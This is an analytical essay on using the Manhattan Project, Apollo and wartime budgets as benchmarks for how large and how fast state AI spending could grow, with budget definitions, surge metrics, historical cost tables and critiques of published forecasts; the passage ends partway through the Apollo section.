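# Wartime and megaproject spending as benchmarks for state AI budgets

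## The question, the budget terms and how to measure a spending surge

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use twentieth-century government spending as a benchmark to estimate how much money a state could put into AI if it were determined enough. Some of their examples are surges, in which a government multiplied its spending on one purpose within a few years. The United States did this for the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and in the 1960s for Apollo, the programme that put astronauts on the Moon. It did so on a far larger scale in the Second World War, and again after the Korean War broke out in 1950. Forecasters also use the example of the Soviet Union, which kept a heavy military budget for decades.

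If a government came to believe that more spending on AI would be decisive in war or economic competition, how large could its AI budget become, and how soon? Size and speed need separate evidence, because a country might be able to devote 5% of its national output to AI but need six years, a very long time in AI, to reach that level.

A spending overhang is the gap between what a country now spends on AI and what it could quickly spend if the returns looked decisive. If the overhang is large, a few government officials could speed up AI development at short notice by deciding to spend more, without waiting for a technical advance. If it is small, spending is already close to its limit, and faster progress has to come from cheaper chips or better algorithms. The size of the overhang in 2026 depends heavily on the benchmark. Private AI investment in the United States is already a larger share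 of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) than the Manhattan Project or Apollo was at its peak, so only the larger mobilizations still offer a higher benchmark.

### From money to computing power

AI developers train a model by running an enormous calculation on thousands of specialised chips. They measure that work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. They measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, which is easy to confuse with FLOP. *Grokking bioanchors*, an explainer from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses FLOP for the total work that goes into a model and FLOP/s for the power of the hardware.

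Money turns into training compute by a short multiplication:

training compute = money spent on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × seconds of running × fraction of top speed achieved

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, supply realistic values. They assume that 80% of the budget goes on hardware, that each dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chips buys about 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and that the chips run for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. With those values, a budget of $1 billion buys about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly three times their figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Ten times the money buys ten times the compute, provided that it buys more chips and doesn't just push up their price. After the training run, the owner can still use the chips to train the next model or run many copies of the finished one.

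Better hardware explains only part of the growth in AI compute. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, cites Epoch AI's estimates that the compute in frontier models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year from 2010, while hardware performance improved by a factor of about 1.35 a year. The remaining factor of about 3.1 a year must have come from more chips, longer runs and better use of the chips. More chips and longer runs cost money, so a forecast of AI progress needs some view of how far spending can rise.

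### How the comparison entered AI forecasting

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 workshop paper, Levin and Maas asked how anyone could tell that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had come within reach of a Manhattan-style effort. They defined AGI as AI that is at least human-level in every cognitive domain. They proposed that research might reach a "runway", a stage at which scientists have made the key theoretical breakthroughs and engineers can work on the remaining problems in parallel. They argue that money does little before that stage. The United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew how to allocate the funds. Once research reaches the runway, a state could sprint, compressing a decade or more of progress into between three and a half years, as in the Manhattan Project,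 and eight years, as in Apollo.

Levin and Maas used the same two programmes to estimate the cost of such a sprint. They put each at about 0.4% of GDP at its peak, or roughly $80 billion a year in the American economy of 2020. By contrast, they put the construction of ITER, the international fusion reactor, at just under $2 billion a year. ITER is a comparable feat of engineering but lacks the strategic urgency. The 0.4% figure is the peak yearly budget of one project under one government. It isn't a ceiling, and precedent from a single government would be thin evidence for one. Levin and Maas also thought the private sector effectively couldn't afford a sprint of this size, but private AI investment has since made that judgement outdated.

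Levin and Maas's argument about timing has held up better. They argue that states will keep asking whether any amount of money would get them to AGI, and will have little reason to spend while the answer is no. Once a state decides that enough money would work, it must assume that its rivals have concluded the same. Levin and Maas therefore expect a pre-emptive rush, perhaps even before the science is ready. If they are right, a budget built on slow annual increases is a poor guide to what a frightened government would spend.

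Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead tried to forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft she published as work in progress, she first estimated how much compute the training would take, then the year in which someone could pay for it. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), an episode of the podcast AXRP, she explained that her proxy was the computing cost of training a single model, which its owners would then copy and deploy everywhere.

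Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's draft on her projected spending path. In it, the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, doubling about every two years. Growth then slows until spending reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, after which spending grows only as fast as that economy, at about 3% a year. Cotra based the 1% cap on the Manhattan Project, which she put at about 1.7% of one year's GDP over five years, and Apollo, which she put at about 3.6% over its four peak years.

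So Cotra used the cost of whole programmes, including their factories, salaries and failed work, to cap the cost of a single computing job. This is more reasonable than it sounds, because she also estimated that an entire AI project would cost between 2 and 10 times as much as the compute for its final training run. A run at the 1% cap would therefore belong to a project costing between 2% and 10% of a year's GDP. The lower part of that range is close to her totals for the two historical programmes, and the top is nearly three times her figure for Apollo. Anyone who quotes "Cotra's 1%" as a limit on national AI spending has misread it, because it covers only the compute for one training run.

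Other forecasters found her path too steep. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a transparent incentive to build a transformative model sets an upper bound on spending and shouldn't serve as a median. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Their median for the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million in compute. Their figures to 2050 imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years, compared with Hadshar's figure of 2.5 years for Cotra. When Hadshar fed the superforecasters' numbers into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Spending growth accounted for more of the difference than any other input Hadshar could compare. But by 2023 training runs had already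 cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024, while Cotra's $1 billion for 2025, which she had lowered in 2022, still looked high.

The comparison reached Congress in November 2024 in the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations between the two countries. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) describes the annual report as a roadmap for legislators. That year's report made 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The top one was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). The Commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* reports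 that it also asked for multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies.

The Commission's recommendation named no sum, so anyone who reads "Manhattan Project-like" as a budget has to supply the number. In 2025, Berg and Ho used 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project, equivalent to about $122 billion a year, and 0.8% for the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) at the height of Apollo, equivalent to about $244 billion a year. They then calculated how much training compute such a sum could buy.

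A training run is one job on one cluster of chips. A project's budget covers many runs, along with staff, buildings and failed experiments. An industry includes several rival projects and the data centres that serve ordinary customers. When American AI companies together invest more than 0.4% of GDP, that doesn't mean any one project has resources on the scale of the Manhattan Project, still less that anyone has spent that much on a single model. Conversely, a state that took over existing private clusters could create a very large project while adding almost nothing to national spending.

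### Budget terms

Historical sources often give different figures for "the budget" of the same programme in the same year. Much of the disagreement comes from counting the money at different stages.

An appropriation, also called budget authority, is legal authority from a legislature to commit public money. An obligation is a binding commitment to pay, such as a signed contract. An outlay is money the government has paid out. If a parliament appropriates 10 billion for data centres, the ministry might sign contracts for 7 billion and pay builders 2 billion by the end of the year. All three figures would be correct, and a newspaper could report any of them as that year's spending. The differences grow in a surge because appropriations can jump overnight, while outlays have to wait until goods or work are delivered. Outlays are the better measure of the resources a programme is using, while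 appropriations better indicate what its backers intend.

All of these differ from a project's initial estimate. When Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, asked Roosevelt to approve an expanded bomb programme, he guessed that it would cost $400 million. It eventually cost about $2 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

A fiscal year is the twelve months over which a government keeps its accounts, and it often differs from the calendar year. The American federal fiscal year now runs from October to September and is named for the year in which it ends. Until the mid-1970s it ran from July to June, so "fiscal 1945" began in July 1944. GDP figures usually follow the calendar year, so dividing fiscal-year spending by GDP introduces an error, which is small when spending is steady and larger when it doubles every few months.

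Companies report capital expenditure, or capex, which is what they spend on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Capex leaves out most wages and electricity, which a government programme's outlays normally include. Comparing corporate AI capex with the full cost of the Manhattan Project therefore somewhat understates corporate spending.

### Four measures of a surge

Four measures are enough to compare almost any two surges.

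- Peak share = spending in the programme's largest year ÷ GDP in that same year.
- Share gain = peak share − share before the surge, in percentage points of GDP.
- Time to peak = year of the peak share − year of a stated starting event.
- Ramp factor = (peak share ÷ starting share)^(1/n), where n is the number of years between the two. The same formula works with budgets in place of shares.

The ramp factor is the average multiple by which the share or the budget grew each year. A doubling every two years, as in Cotra's path to 2040, is a ramp factor of about 1.41.

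Veldria is an invented country whose currency is the crown, and all the figures in this example are made up. In year 0, a rival state tests a new weapon, and Veldria responds by expanding its own small programme.

| Year | GDP (billion crowns) | Programme spending (billion crowns) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1,030 | 4.1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 1,070 | 12.8 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1,130 | 28.3 | 2.5% |
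| 4 | 1,200 | 38.4 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 1,240 | 31.0 | 2.5% |

Spending is largest in year 4, so the peak share is 38.4 ÷ 1,200, or 3.2%. The share gain is 3.2 − 0.2, or 3.0 percentage points. The time to peak, counted from the rival's test, is four years. The share grew sixteenfold over those four years, and the fourth root of 16 is 2, so the ramp factor is 2.0. The ramp factor for the budget in crowns is slightly higher, about 2.09, because Veldria's GDP also grew.

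Share gain and peak share are nearly equal here because the programme started from almost nothing. They would be far apart for a country that already had a large army, and share gain would then better measure what the government had newly mobilized. The ramp factor, by contrast, works poorly for programmes that start small. It is undefined if spending starts from zero, and too high to be useful if the programme starts with a few scientists and a small grant. For new projects, it is safer to measure from the first year of substantial spending and to state which year that is.

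### Choices that change the answer

Veldria spent 114.6 billion crowns on the programme in years 1 to 5. That total equals 9.6% of GDP in year 4, but this figure exaggerates the programme's size because it compares five years of spending with one year of GDP. Spending was 2.0% of the combined GDP of the five years, and its annual share peaked at 3.2%.

The same thing happens with real programmes. Moneyzine's *How much did the Manhattan Project cost?*, a page on a personal-finance site and not an authoritative source on economic history, divides a total of $1.889 billion by the combined American GDP of 1942 to 1946 and gets 0.18%. Dividing the same total by the average annual GDP for those years gives 0.9%. Levin and Maas count only the peak year and get 0.4%. Cotra's 1.7% is higher than all of these. Getting 1.7% from Moneyzine's total would require a GDP of about $111 billion, but the page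 puts American GDP at $166 billion as early as 1942. Her figure looks about twice as high as it should be, though a round cap of 1% doesn't depend closely on it.

Published figures for Apollo differ partly because some cover all of NASA and others only the Moon programme. Berg and Ho's 0.8% for the whole agency and Levin and Maas's 0.4% for the programme can therefore both be reasonable. But even the wider definition doesn't explain Cotra's figure of 3.6% over four years. That averages 0.9% a year, and an average can't exceed the peak of 0.8%, so she must have used a different numerator or denominator from Berg and Ho.

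The choice of starting event matters most when measuring speed. A surge usually follows a shock, such as an attack or a rival's technical success, but the first large contracts may come years later. Veldria's spending peaked four years after the rival's test and two years after the first large contracts, signed in year 2, with a ramp factor of about 1.63 when measured from the contracts. Analysts should count from the shock to measure how fast a state can react, and from the contracts to measure how fast an existing programme can grow. Levin and Maas's range of three and a half to eight years measures something else, the time to success.

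Some writers divide by the government's budget instead of by GDP. In year 4, the programme takes 12.8% of the budget if Veldria's government spends a quarter of GDP, and 8% if it spends 40%. The programme uses the same amount of the country's labour and materials in both cases. A share of the budget is a decent measure of political priority, but it makes any programme look larger when the government spends a small share of GDP. It also can't be used to compare the programme with private investment, which isn't in the budget.

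The most common mistake, though, is to quote an old programme's cost in today's money and stop there. Return to Veldria sixty years after its peak, and suppose that prices have risen tenfold and real output eightfold. GDP is now 96,000 billion crowns. Adjusted for inflation, the peak year cost 384 billion in today's crowns, which is a mere 0.4% of today's GDP. But Veldria didn't give up 0.4% of its output; it gave up 3.2%. The same sacrifice today would cost 3,072 billion, eight times as much. In general:

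equivalent effort today = inflation-adjusted cost × (real GDP now ÷ real GDP then)

The share of GDP spent on a past programme is the right quantity for estimating how much of its economy a state might divert to AI. Inflation adjustment instead shows roughly what it would cost to buy the old programme's goods again. The share should be converted to money only at the end, using the GDP of the year in question, and even then the money figure is soon out of date. Levin and Maas converted 0.4% of GDP to $80 billion in 2020, while Berg and Ho converted the same share to $122 billion five years later.

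This matters more for older cases. In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, the investor Tunguz puts the peak year of American spending on the Second World War at $1,152 billion in 2025 dollars. That is less than 4% of the 2025 economy of about $30.5 trillion implied by Berg and Ho's figures, which sounds like a demanding but ordinary defence budget, yet the war took more than a third of US output at the time. Tunguz avoids this distortion by calculating each programme's percentage from the GDP of its own year.

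## The Manhattan Project: a small share of GDP with first claim on resources

At its peak in 1944, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP. This share understates the resources the project used, because the government also gave it priority over other war programmes for machine tools, skilled workers and metals.

### From $6,000 to $111 million a month

In 1939, scientists who feared that Germany might be building an atomic bomb urged the American government to speed up its own research. Roosevelt approved research on uranium that October, according to the Department of Energy (2010). Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the first outlay, in February 1940, at $6,000.

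The decision to build a bomb came in steps, beginning before the United States entered the war. Vannevar Bush discussed it with Roosevelt on October 9, 1941, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* describes a meeting on December 18, eleven days after Pearl Harbor, at which the committee in charge of uranium research discussed a new policy of "all-out effort". The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) dates Roosevelt's tentative approval to January 1942 and his final approval to December 1942.

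Monthly spending figures for the project begin in August 1942. Stan Norris, who wrote a book about the project, copied them from Hewlett and Anderson's *The New World*, the official history of the agency that took over the project. He posted them in a comment on a blog post by the historian Alex Wellerstein. The post, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), counts the workforce. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

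| Month | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | – | 2.0 | 69.0 | 68.3 | 19.1 |
| February | – | 6.8 | 61.3 | 64.0 | 18.1 |
| March | – | 6.0 | 55.3 | 60.2 | 18.6 |
| April | – | 8.5 | 93.0 | 47.8 | 16.8 |
| May | – | 14.4 | 89.3 | 69.1 | 18.3 |
| June | – | 23.2 | 78.5 | 54.6 | 18.7 |
| July | – | 25.1 | 73.5 | 47.2 | 11.7 |
| August | 15.0 | 41.3 | 111.4 | 43.4 | 48.2 |
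| September | 0.02 | 48.3 | 71.3 | 51.2 | 11.8 |
| October | 0.1 | 55.0 | 80.8 | 58.8 | 17.2 |
| November | 0.1 | 68.0 | 81.8 | 23.9 | 54.0 |
| December | 0.9 | 45.9 | 74.2 | 21.9 | 28.6 |
| Year | 16.1 | 344.6 | 939.4 | 610.3 | 281.0 |

Almost all of the 1942 total is one transfer of $15 million to the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime science agency. The Army's own spending was still below $1 million in December 1942, the month of the final approval. Eleven months later it reached $68 million, close to the 1944 monthly average of $78 million.

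Atomic Archive puts the project's spending at $100 million a month by mid-1944, and other accounts often repeat this figure. In Norris's series, only August 1944 exceeds that amount, and the quarter with the highest spending, April to June, averaged $87 million a month. The figure is a fair description of the peak, but multiplying it by twelve gives $1.2 billion, 28% more than the project spent that year.

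Employment followed much the same curve, peaking at 125,310 in June 1944, 22 months after the build-up began by Wellerstein's count. Construction had peaked a few months earlier, and plant operators were by then replacing the builders. Wellerstein estimates the peak workforce at about 0.2% of the American labour force, half the project's share of GDP. The project bought a lot of equipment, and the count presumably leaves out the factory workers who made it, which would help explain the difference.

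To keep 125,000 people on the job, contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, an average of 20% of the construction workers left or lost their jobs every month.

### Which peak share is right

The project spent $939.4 million in 1944. The GDP figure is less certain, but the totals behind Moneyzine's calculation imply an average of roughly $220 billion a year for 1943 to 1946, which makes the project's share 0.43% of GDP. The average doesn't need to be exact, because the share rounds to 0.4% for any GDP between about $209 billion and $268 billion.

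The Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, also gives 0.4%, but it wrongly names 1946 as the peak year. The project spent $281 million in 1946, less than a third of the 1944 total and about 0.13% of GDP. Using fiscal years doesn't explain the date either, since spending was $857 million in fiscal 1945 and $356 million in fiscal 1946. The Service took its spending data from the same official history as Norris, so "1946" looks like an error in the notes to a table whose percentage is correct. Brookings, a think tank that published a study of the cost of American nuclear weapons, names 1944 as the year of highest spending, and the monthly figures confirm this.

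The popular table by Tunguz puts the Manhattan Project at 0.9% of GDP in its peak year, which he gives as 1945. Actual spending that year was $610 million, or about 0.3% of GDP. Tunguz divided the whole project's cost by one year of output, the same mistake that turned Veldria's 3.2% into 9.6%. He lists 1945 spending as $36 billion in 2025 dollars. Elsewhere he converts $63 billion of military spending in 1944 into $1,152 billion, a factor of about 18, and dividing $36 billion by that factor gives roughly $2 billion, the cost of the whole project.

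Manhattan Project spending was 0.4% of GDP in 1944, and its share of GDP had risen by 0.4 percentage points. The table shows the time to peak from three starting events.

| Starting event | Years to 1944, the peak year | Time to August 1944, the peak month |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' warning and first approval of research, 1939 | 5 | 4 years 10 months (from October 1939) |
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | 3 | 2 years 8 months |
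| Final approval, December 1942 | 2 | 1 year 8 months |

Pearl Harbor is the obvious triggering shock, though Vannevar Bush had already discussed the bomb with Roosevelt two months earlier. Counting from 1939 includes more than two years in which scientists were still finding out whether a bomb was possible, so it mostly measures the pace of the research.

The budget's ramp factor is about 20 measured from the first $6,000 in 1940, and 7.6 measured from 1942, though that year's total is mostly the one transfer. Measured from 1943, the first year of substantial spending, it is 2.7, the most relevant figure for a state that wants to expand an already large AI programme.

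### Factories, and several routes to the same material

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the project's cost through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion. Only 4% of that went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, although it gets most of the attention in popular accounts.

| Where the money went | Cost (million dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge: K-25 plant (gaseous diffusion) | 512 | 27% |
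| Oak Ridge: Y-12 plant (electromagnetic separation) | 478 | 25% |
| Oak Ridge: S-50 plant (thermal diffusion) | 16 | 1% |
| Oak Ridge: headquarters, utilities and laboratories | 183 | 10% |
| Hanford | 390 | 21% |
| Uranium, graphite and other special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

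Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, accounted for 63% of the project's spending. Its three big plants, K-25, Y-12 and S-50, used different methods to enrich uranium, which means raising the proportion of the rare form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Hanford made plutonium, an alternative bomb material. The heavy water plants were also a backup, in case graphite didn't work in Hanford's reactors.

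The government paid for this duplication because nobody knew which method would succeed. In June 1942 Roosevelt approved a report that listed four ways to make the explosive material, and two years later the question was still open. According to Atomic Archive, in the summer of 1944 Y-12 was having operating problems, K-25 still lacked a workable version of the barrier its process depended on, and Hanford was short of uranium fuel. Monthly spending peaked that August, before project leaders could be sure that any of the main plants would deliver in time.

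Wellerstein says the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Using figures from the official history, he puts 73% of the total cost under "plant", which probably means construction and large one-off purchases, and 27% under operations. This makes the Manhattan Project a better comparison for a programme of data centres than people might expect from its reputation as a gathering of physicists. In both cases most of the money goes on buildings, equipment and power supply, and the better-known design work accounts for little of it.

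The 73% figure also gives a fairer benchmark for corporate capex. If that proportion held in 1944, the project's capital spending peaked at about 0.3% of GDP. This estimate is rough because no one appears to know what each plant cost in each year, and construction probably made up more of the spending early on.

A data centre is easier to reuse than K-25 or Hanford, which could make bomb material and little else. If a method had failed, the government would have been left with a very expensive plant it had little use for, whereas the owner of a data centre can rent it out or train a different model on it. Companies also already know how to build data centres, so a state would have less need to build plants for several methods in case some failed, which took up so much of the Oak Ridge budget. It might still back several laboratories if it didn't know which approach to training would work.

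### A budget that almost nobody in Congress had seen

An early estimate put the Manhattan Project's cost at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, according to the Congressional Research Service. The project spent $1.3 billion over those three years, nearly nine times as much, and its total cost reached $2.2 billion by the end of 1946. The first budget for this crash programme was a very poor guide to its eventual size, so a forecaster should be careful with the first figure a government announces for AI.

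The project could easily outgrow its budget partly because hardly anyone was in a position to object. In Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who traced the funding, explains that officials at first took money Congress had voted for other purposes, such as the Army Corps of Engineers. By the end of January 1944, the project had spent about $430 million.

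Officials then decided that they could no longer fund the project with money from other programmes. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, met the leaders of the House together with Bush and General Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, and there was a similar meeting for the Senate. They asked the leaders to hide the money and prevent any debate about it. Congress authorized $800 million that year under the heading "expediting production", and only seven or eight of its members knew what it was for. Edmondson found no real discussion of the item in the floor debates. The Congressional Research Service notes that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote that the arrangement of February 1944 amounted to a blank cheque.

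Keeping the project secret took continuing effort. Patterson (1945), a memo by the War Department official who handled much of this business, describes asking a House subcommittee in closed session for permission to move other War Department money into "Expediting Production". He also recalls persuading Albert Engel, a Republican congressman who hunted for waste in military spending, not to visit one of the sites. Engel kept asking, and he and a few colleagues finally toured Oak Ridge in 1945, according to Edmondson.

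The Manhattan Project suggests that a spending surge could be hard to spot as it happens. At its peak, the project took about 1% of federal spending, but an outsider who read every line of the published budget wouldn't have found it. The wartime press was censored, and the military budget was so large that $800 million didn't stand out. A peacetime government would find it harder to hide the same share of GDP, though it could still start by diverting money from existing programmes, as Roosevelt's officials did.

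### First claim on tools, workers and metal

In 1943 the project needed priority with suppliers as well as money, because American factories were already full of war orders. The War Production Board gave each programme a priority rating, and manufacturers had to schedule their orders by rating.

The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation that ran the project, explains in its official history how it used this system. The project's general rating in July 1942 was only AA-3, the same as other war construction, because a higher one would have drawn attention. It didn't reach AA-1 until July 1944, near the peak of spending. But from September 1942 Groves and his staff could give AAA, the highest rating, to any single order that they couldn't otherwise get in time. No other programme had that authority. In early 1943, when the District wanted $5 million of equipment from General Electric,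 about 80% of the company's orders already carried ratings above AA-3, so the District upgraded its order to AAA and got the equipment on time.

The Manhattan District used AAA priority sparingly. AAA orders came to a little over $77 million by March 1946, less than 4% of the project's spending. Even so, in the five months from October 1944 the District accounted for 41% of the value of AAA ratings, compared with 23% for the rest of the Army. A few scarce parts could hold up a whole plant, so AAA priority probably mattered more than its share of spending suggests.

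The District relied as much on scavenging as on priority ratings to get machine tools. Los Alamos needed 70 in early 1944, and manufacturers quoted four to six months for delivery. When officers heard that the Navy was cancelling aircraft contracts at the Brewster plant on Long Island, they posted a man inside to stop anyone else from taking the tools and kept Army trucks waiting outside. Los Alamos got all 70 of the tools it needed. Over the whole project, the District acquired about 4,000 used tools and 5,000 new ones, and nearly all of its construction equipment came from other government projects.

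The magnets at Y-12 were a bigger problem because their coils needed more copper than the District could take without seriously disrupting other war production, especially of shells. Silver also conducts electricity well, and the Treasury had plenty of it. The District first asked for 6,000 tons and, as the plant grew, ended up borrowing about 14,700 tons. That silver was worth roughly $250 million, equal to 11% of the project's total cost, but the project didn't have to buy it.

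Workers were scarce too. The Manhattan District had the top priority for recruitment, and the employment service sent suitable applicants there before offering them any other job. The District borrowed electricians from their employers for ninety days at a time. When it ran short of machinists and toolmakers, the War Manpower Commission forced other companies to release them, over the protests of firms doing urgent war work. Scientists had more bargaining power, and many asked for salaries that the District thought unjustified. It paid them because the project couldn't succeed without them.

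The 0.4% figure doesn't capture any of this. If a government spent the same share on AI today but had to queue for chips, transformers and electricians like any other customer, it would get less for its money or wait longer. The DX rating that the US-China Commission requested for AI in 2024 could therefore matter as much as the budget.

### What a forecaster can take from it

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a government with a settled plan can take a construction-heavy programme from almost nothing to near its full rate of spending in about a year. The main caveat is that the American economy was already at war. The Manhattan District could take over equipment and workers that earlier programmes had assembled, and officials had legal powers over industry that a peacetime government would first have to obtain or revive.

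The Manhattan Project is much weaker evidence about scale. The 0.4% of GDP is only what this project cost, though it is often mistaken for a ceiling. There is little sign that a lack of money ever held the project back. Congressional leaders approved the funds requested for it without a debate, and Groves claimed that the congressmen who toured Oak Ridge asked whether the site needed more, although Edmondson warns against taking everything Groves wrote at face value. The tank programme cost about three times as much, by Brookings' figures, and the war as a whole more than a hundred times as much.

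The project also had a natural stopping point. It needed enough uranium and plutonium for a few bombs, and once its plants could supply that, a second K-25 would have added little to the war effort. Training compute has no such obvious stopping point. A state that believed more compute would bring returns could keep buying chips as long as suppliers could make them and power companies could connect them, so its spending could go well past 0.4% of GDP.

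## Apollo: a peacetime technology programme at full speed

Apollo cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its largest year, roughly the same share as the Manhattan Project. But the United States wasn't fighting a world war in the early 1960s, and Congress debated Apollo's funding in public. Apollo is therefore better evidence of how quickly a government can build up a technology programme in peacetime.

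### From Sputnik to Kennedy's decision

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans feared that their country had also fallen behind in long-range missiles, and Congress created NASA the following summer. The *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) describes the new agency as a conglomerate pieced together from existing programmes. Its core was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a research body with about 8,000 employees and a budget of about $100 million.

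Sputnik brought NASA more money but no commitment to go to the Moon. The agency's budget authority nearly tripled from $331 million in fiscal 1959 to $964 million in fiscal 1961, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. NASA still didn't know whether it would have long-term support for sending people into space. Its engineers studied a Moon landing anyway, and in January 1961 its leaders asked a task group to estimate the cost and time needed, as Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* recounts. Kennedy, who took office that month, approved some extra money for the Saturn rocket but no large increase for Apollo.

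The Soviet Union sent Yuri Gagarin into orbit on April 12, 1961. Six weeks later, Kennedy called for an American landing on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA could respond quickly because it had already done its early studies.

Kennedy backed Apollo for political reasons. According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, he told the agency's head, James Webb, in November 1962 that he was "not that interested in space" and that the Soviet Union had made the Moon a test of the two systems. The shock of Sputnik had led the United States to create an agency and draw up plans, but the programme was funded only after a second shock three and a half years later.

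### What Apollo cost each year

The best yearly figures come from *A new accounting for Apollo* by Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, a group that promotes space exploration. Dreier added up the obligations in NASA's budget submissions to Congress, year by year. He puts Apollo at $25.8 billion between fiscal 1960 and 1973. Adding the robotic lunar probes and Project Gemini, in which astronauts practised the necessary manoeuvres in Earth orbit, brings the total for the lunar effort to $28.0 billion.

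The table lists his figures beside NASA's total outlays from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, which begin in fiscal 1962. The shares are based on the accompanying fiscal-year GDP series.

| Fiscal year | Apollo obligations ($ million) | Share of GDP | NASA outlays ($ million) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 57 | 0.01% | – | – |
| 1961 | 299 | 0.06% | – | – |
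| 1962 | 881 | 0.16% | 1,257 | 0.22% |
| 1963 | 2,001 | 0.33% | 2,552 | 0.43% |
| 1964 | 3,173 | 0.50% | 4,171 | 0.65% |
| 1965 | 3,197 | 0.47% | 5,092 | 0.74% |
| 1966 | 3,334 | 0.44% | 5,933 | 0.79% |
| 1967 | 3,375 | 0.42% | 5,425 | 0.67% |
| 1968 | 3,005 | 0.35% | 4,722 | 0.54% |
| 1969 | 2,454 | 0.26% | 4,251 | 0.45% |
| 1970 | 1,934 | 0.19% | 3,752 | 0.37% |
| 1971 | 1,112 | 0.10% | 3,382 | 0.31% |
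| 1972 | 775 | 0.07% | 3,423 | 0.29% |
| 1973 | 180 | 0.01% | 3,312 | 0.25% |

Apollo's spending in dollars was highest in fiscal 1967, but its share of GDP was highest in fiscal 1964, at 0.50%. Between those years its budget grew by 6%, while GDP grew by 27%. The peak share uses the year of largest spending, so Apollo's is 0.42%.

| Measure | Apollo, from 1957 | Apollo, from 1961 | NASA, from 1957 | NASA, from 1961 |
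|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak share | 0.42% | 0.42% | 0.79% | 0.79% |
| Share gain (percentage points) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Time to peak (years) | 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Ramp factor of the share | undefined | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The NASA columns start from NACA's budget in 1958 and NASA's budget authority in fiscal 1961, since the outlay series doesn't go back that far. Apollo has no ramp factor from 1957 because its spending that year was zero.

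These measures make Apollo look slower than it was. Its budget grew more than tenfold between fiscal 1961 and fiscal 1964, a ramp factor of 2.2, and then stayed nearly flat for three years. Fiscal 1964 ended in June 1964, so Apollo took about three years from Kennedy's speech to get close to its full rate of spending. Forecasters should use those three years to estimate how fast a peacetime government can expand a programme. The five or six years in the table include a long plateau, and the eight years from the speech to the landing mostly reflect how long the engineering took.

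### Why some sources give 0.4% and others 0.8%

The lower figure covers only Apollo, while the higher one covers all of NASA, which spent just over half its money on Apollo between 1960 and 1973. Statisticians have since revised GDP upwards. Averaging the 1965 and 1966 figures from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* to match fiscal 1966 lowers NASA's peak from 0.79% to 0.76% of GDP, which is still about 0.8%.

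Including military satellites and other agencies' work, the federal space budget was $6.8 billion in fiscal 1964, or 1.1% of GDP. This is arguably the closest equivalent to a government's total spending on AI, since that would also be spread across civilian and military agencies.

The Congressional Research Service gives the right percentage for Apollo but the wrong total for NASA. It puts the agency's funding in fiscal 1966 at $4.5 billion, of which $3.0 billion went to Apollo. NASA had $5.2 billion of new budget authority that year and spent $5.9 billion. The Service took its numbers from an old NASA table that Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, tells readers not to use. The table's "NASA Total" covers only the research and development account and omits construction and administration. Dividing $4.5 billion by GDP puts NASA's peak at 0.6%, about a quarter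 too low.

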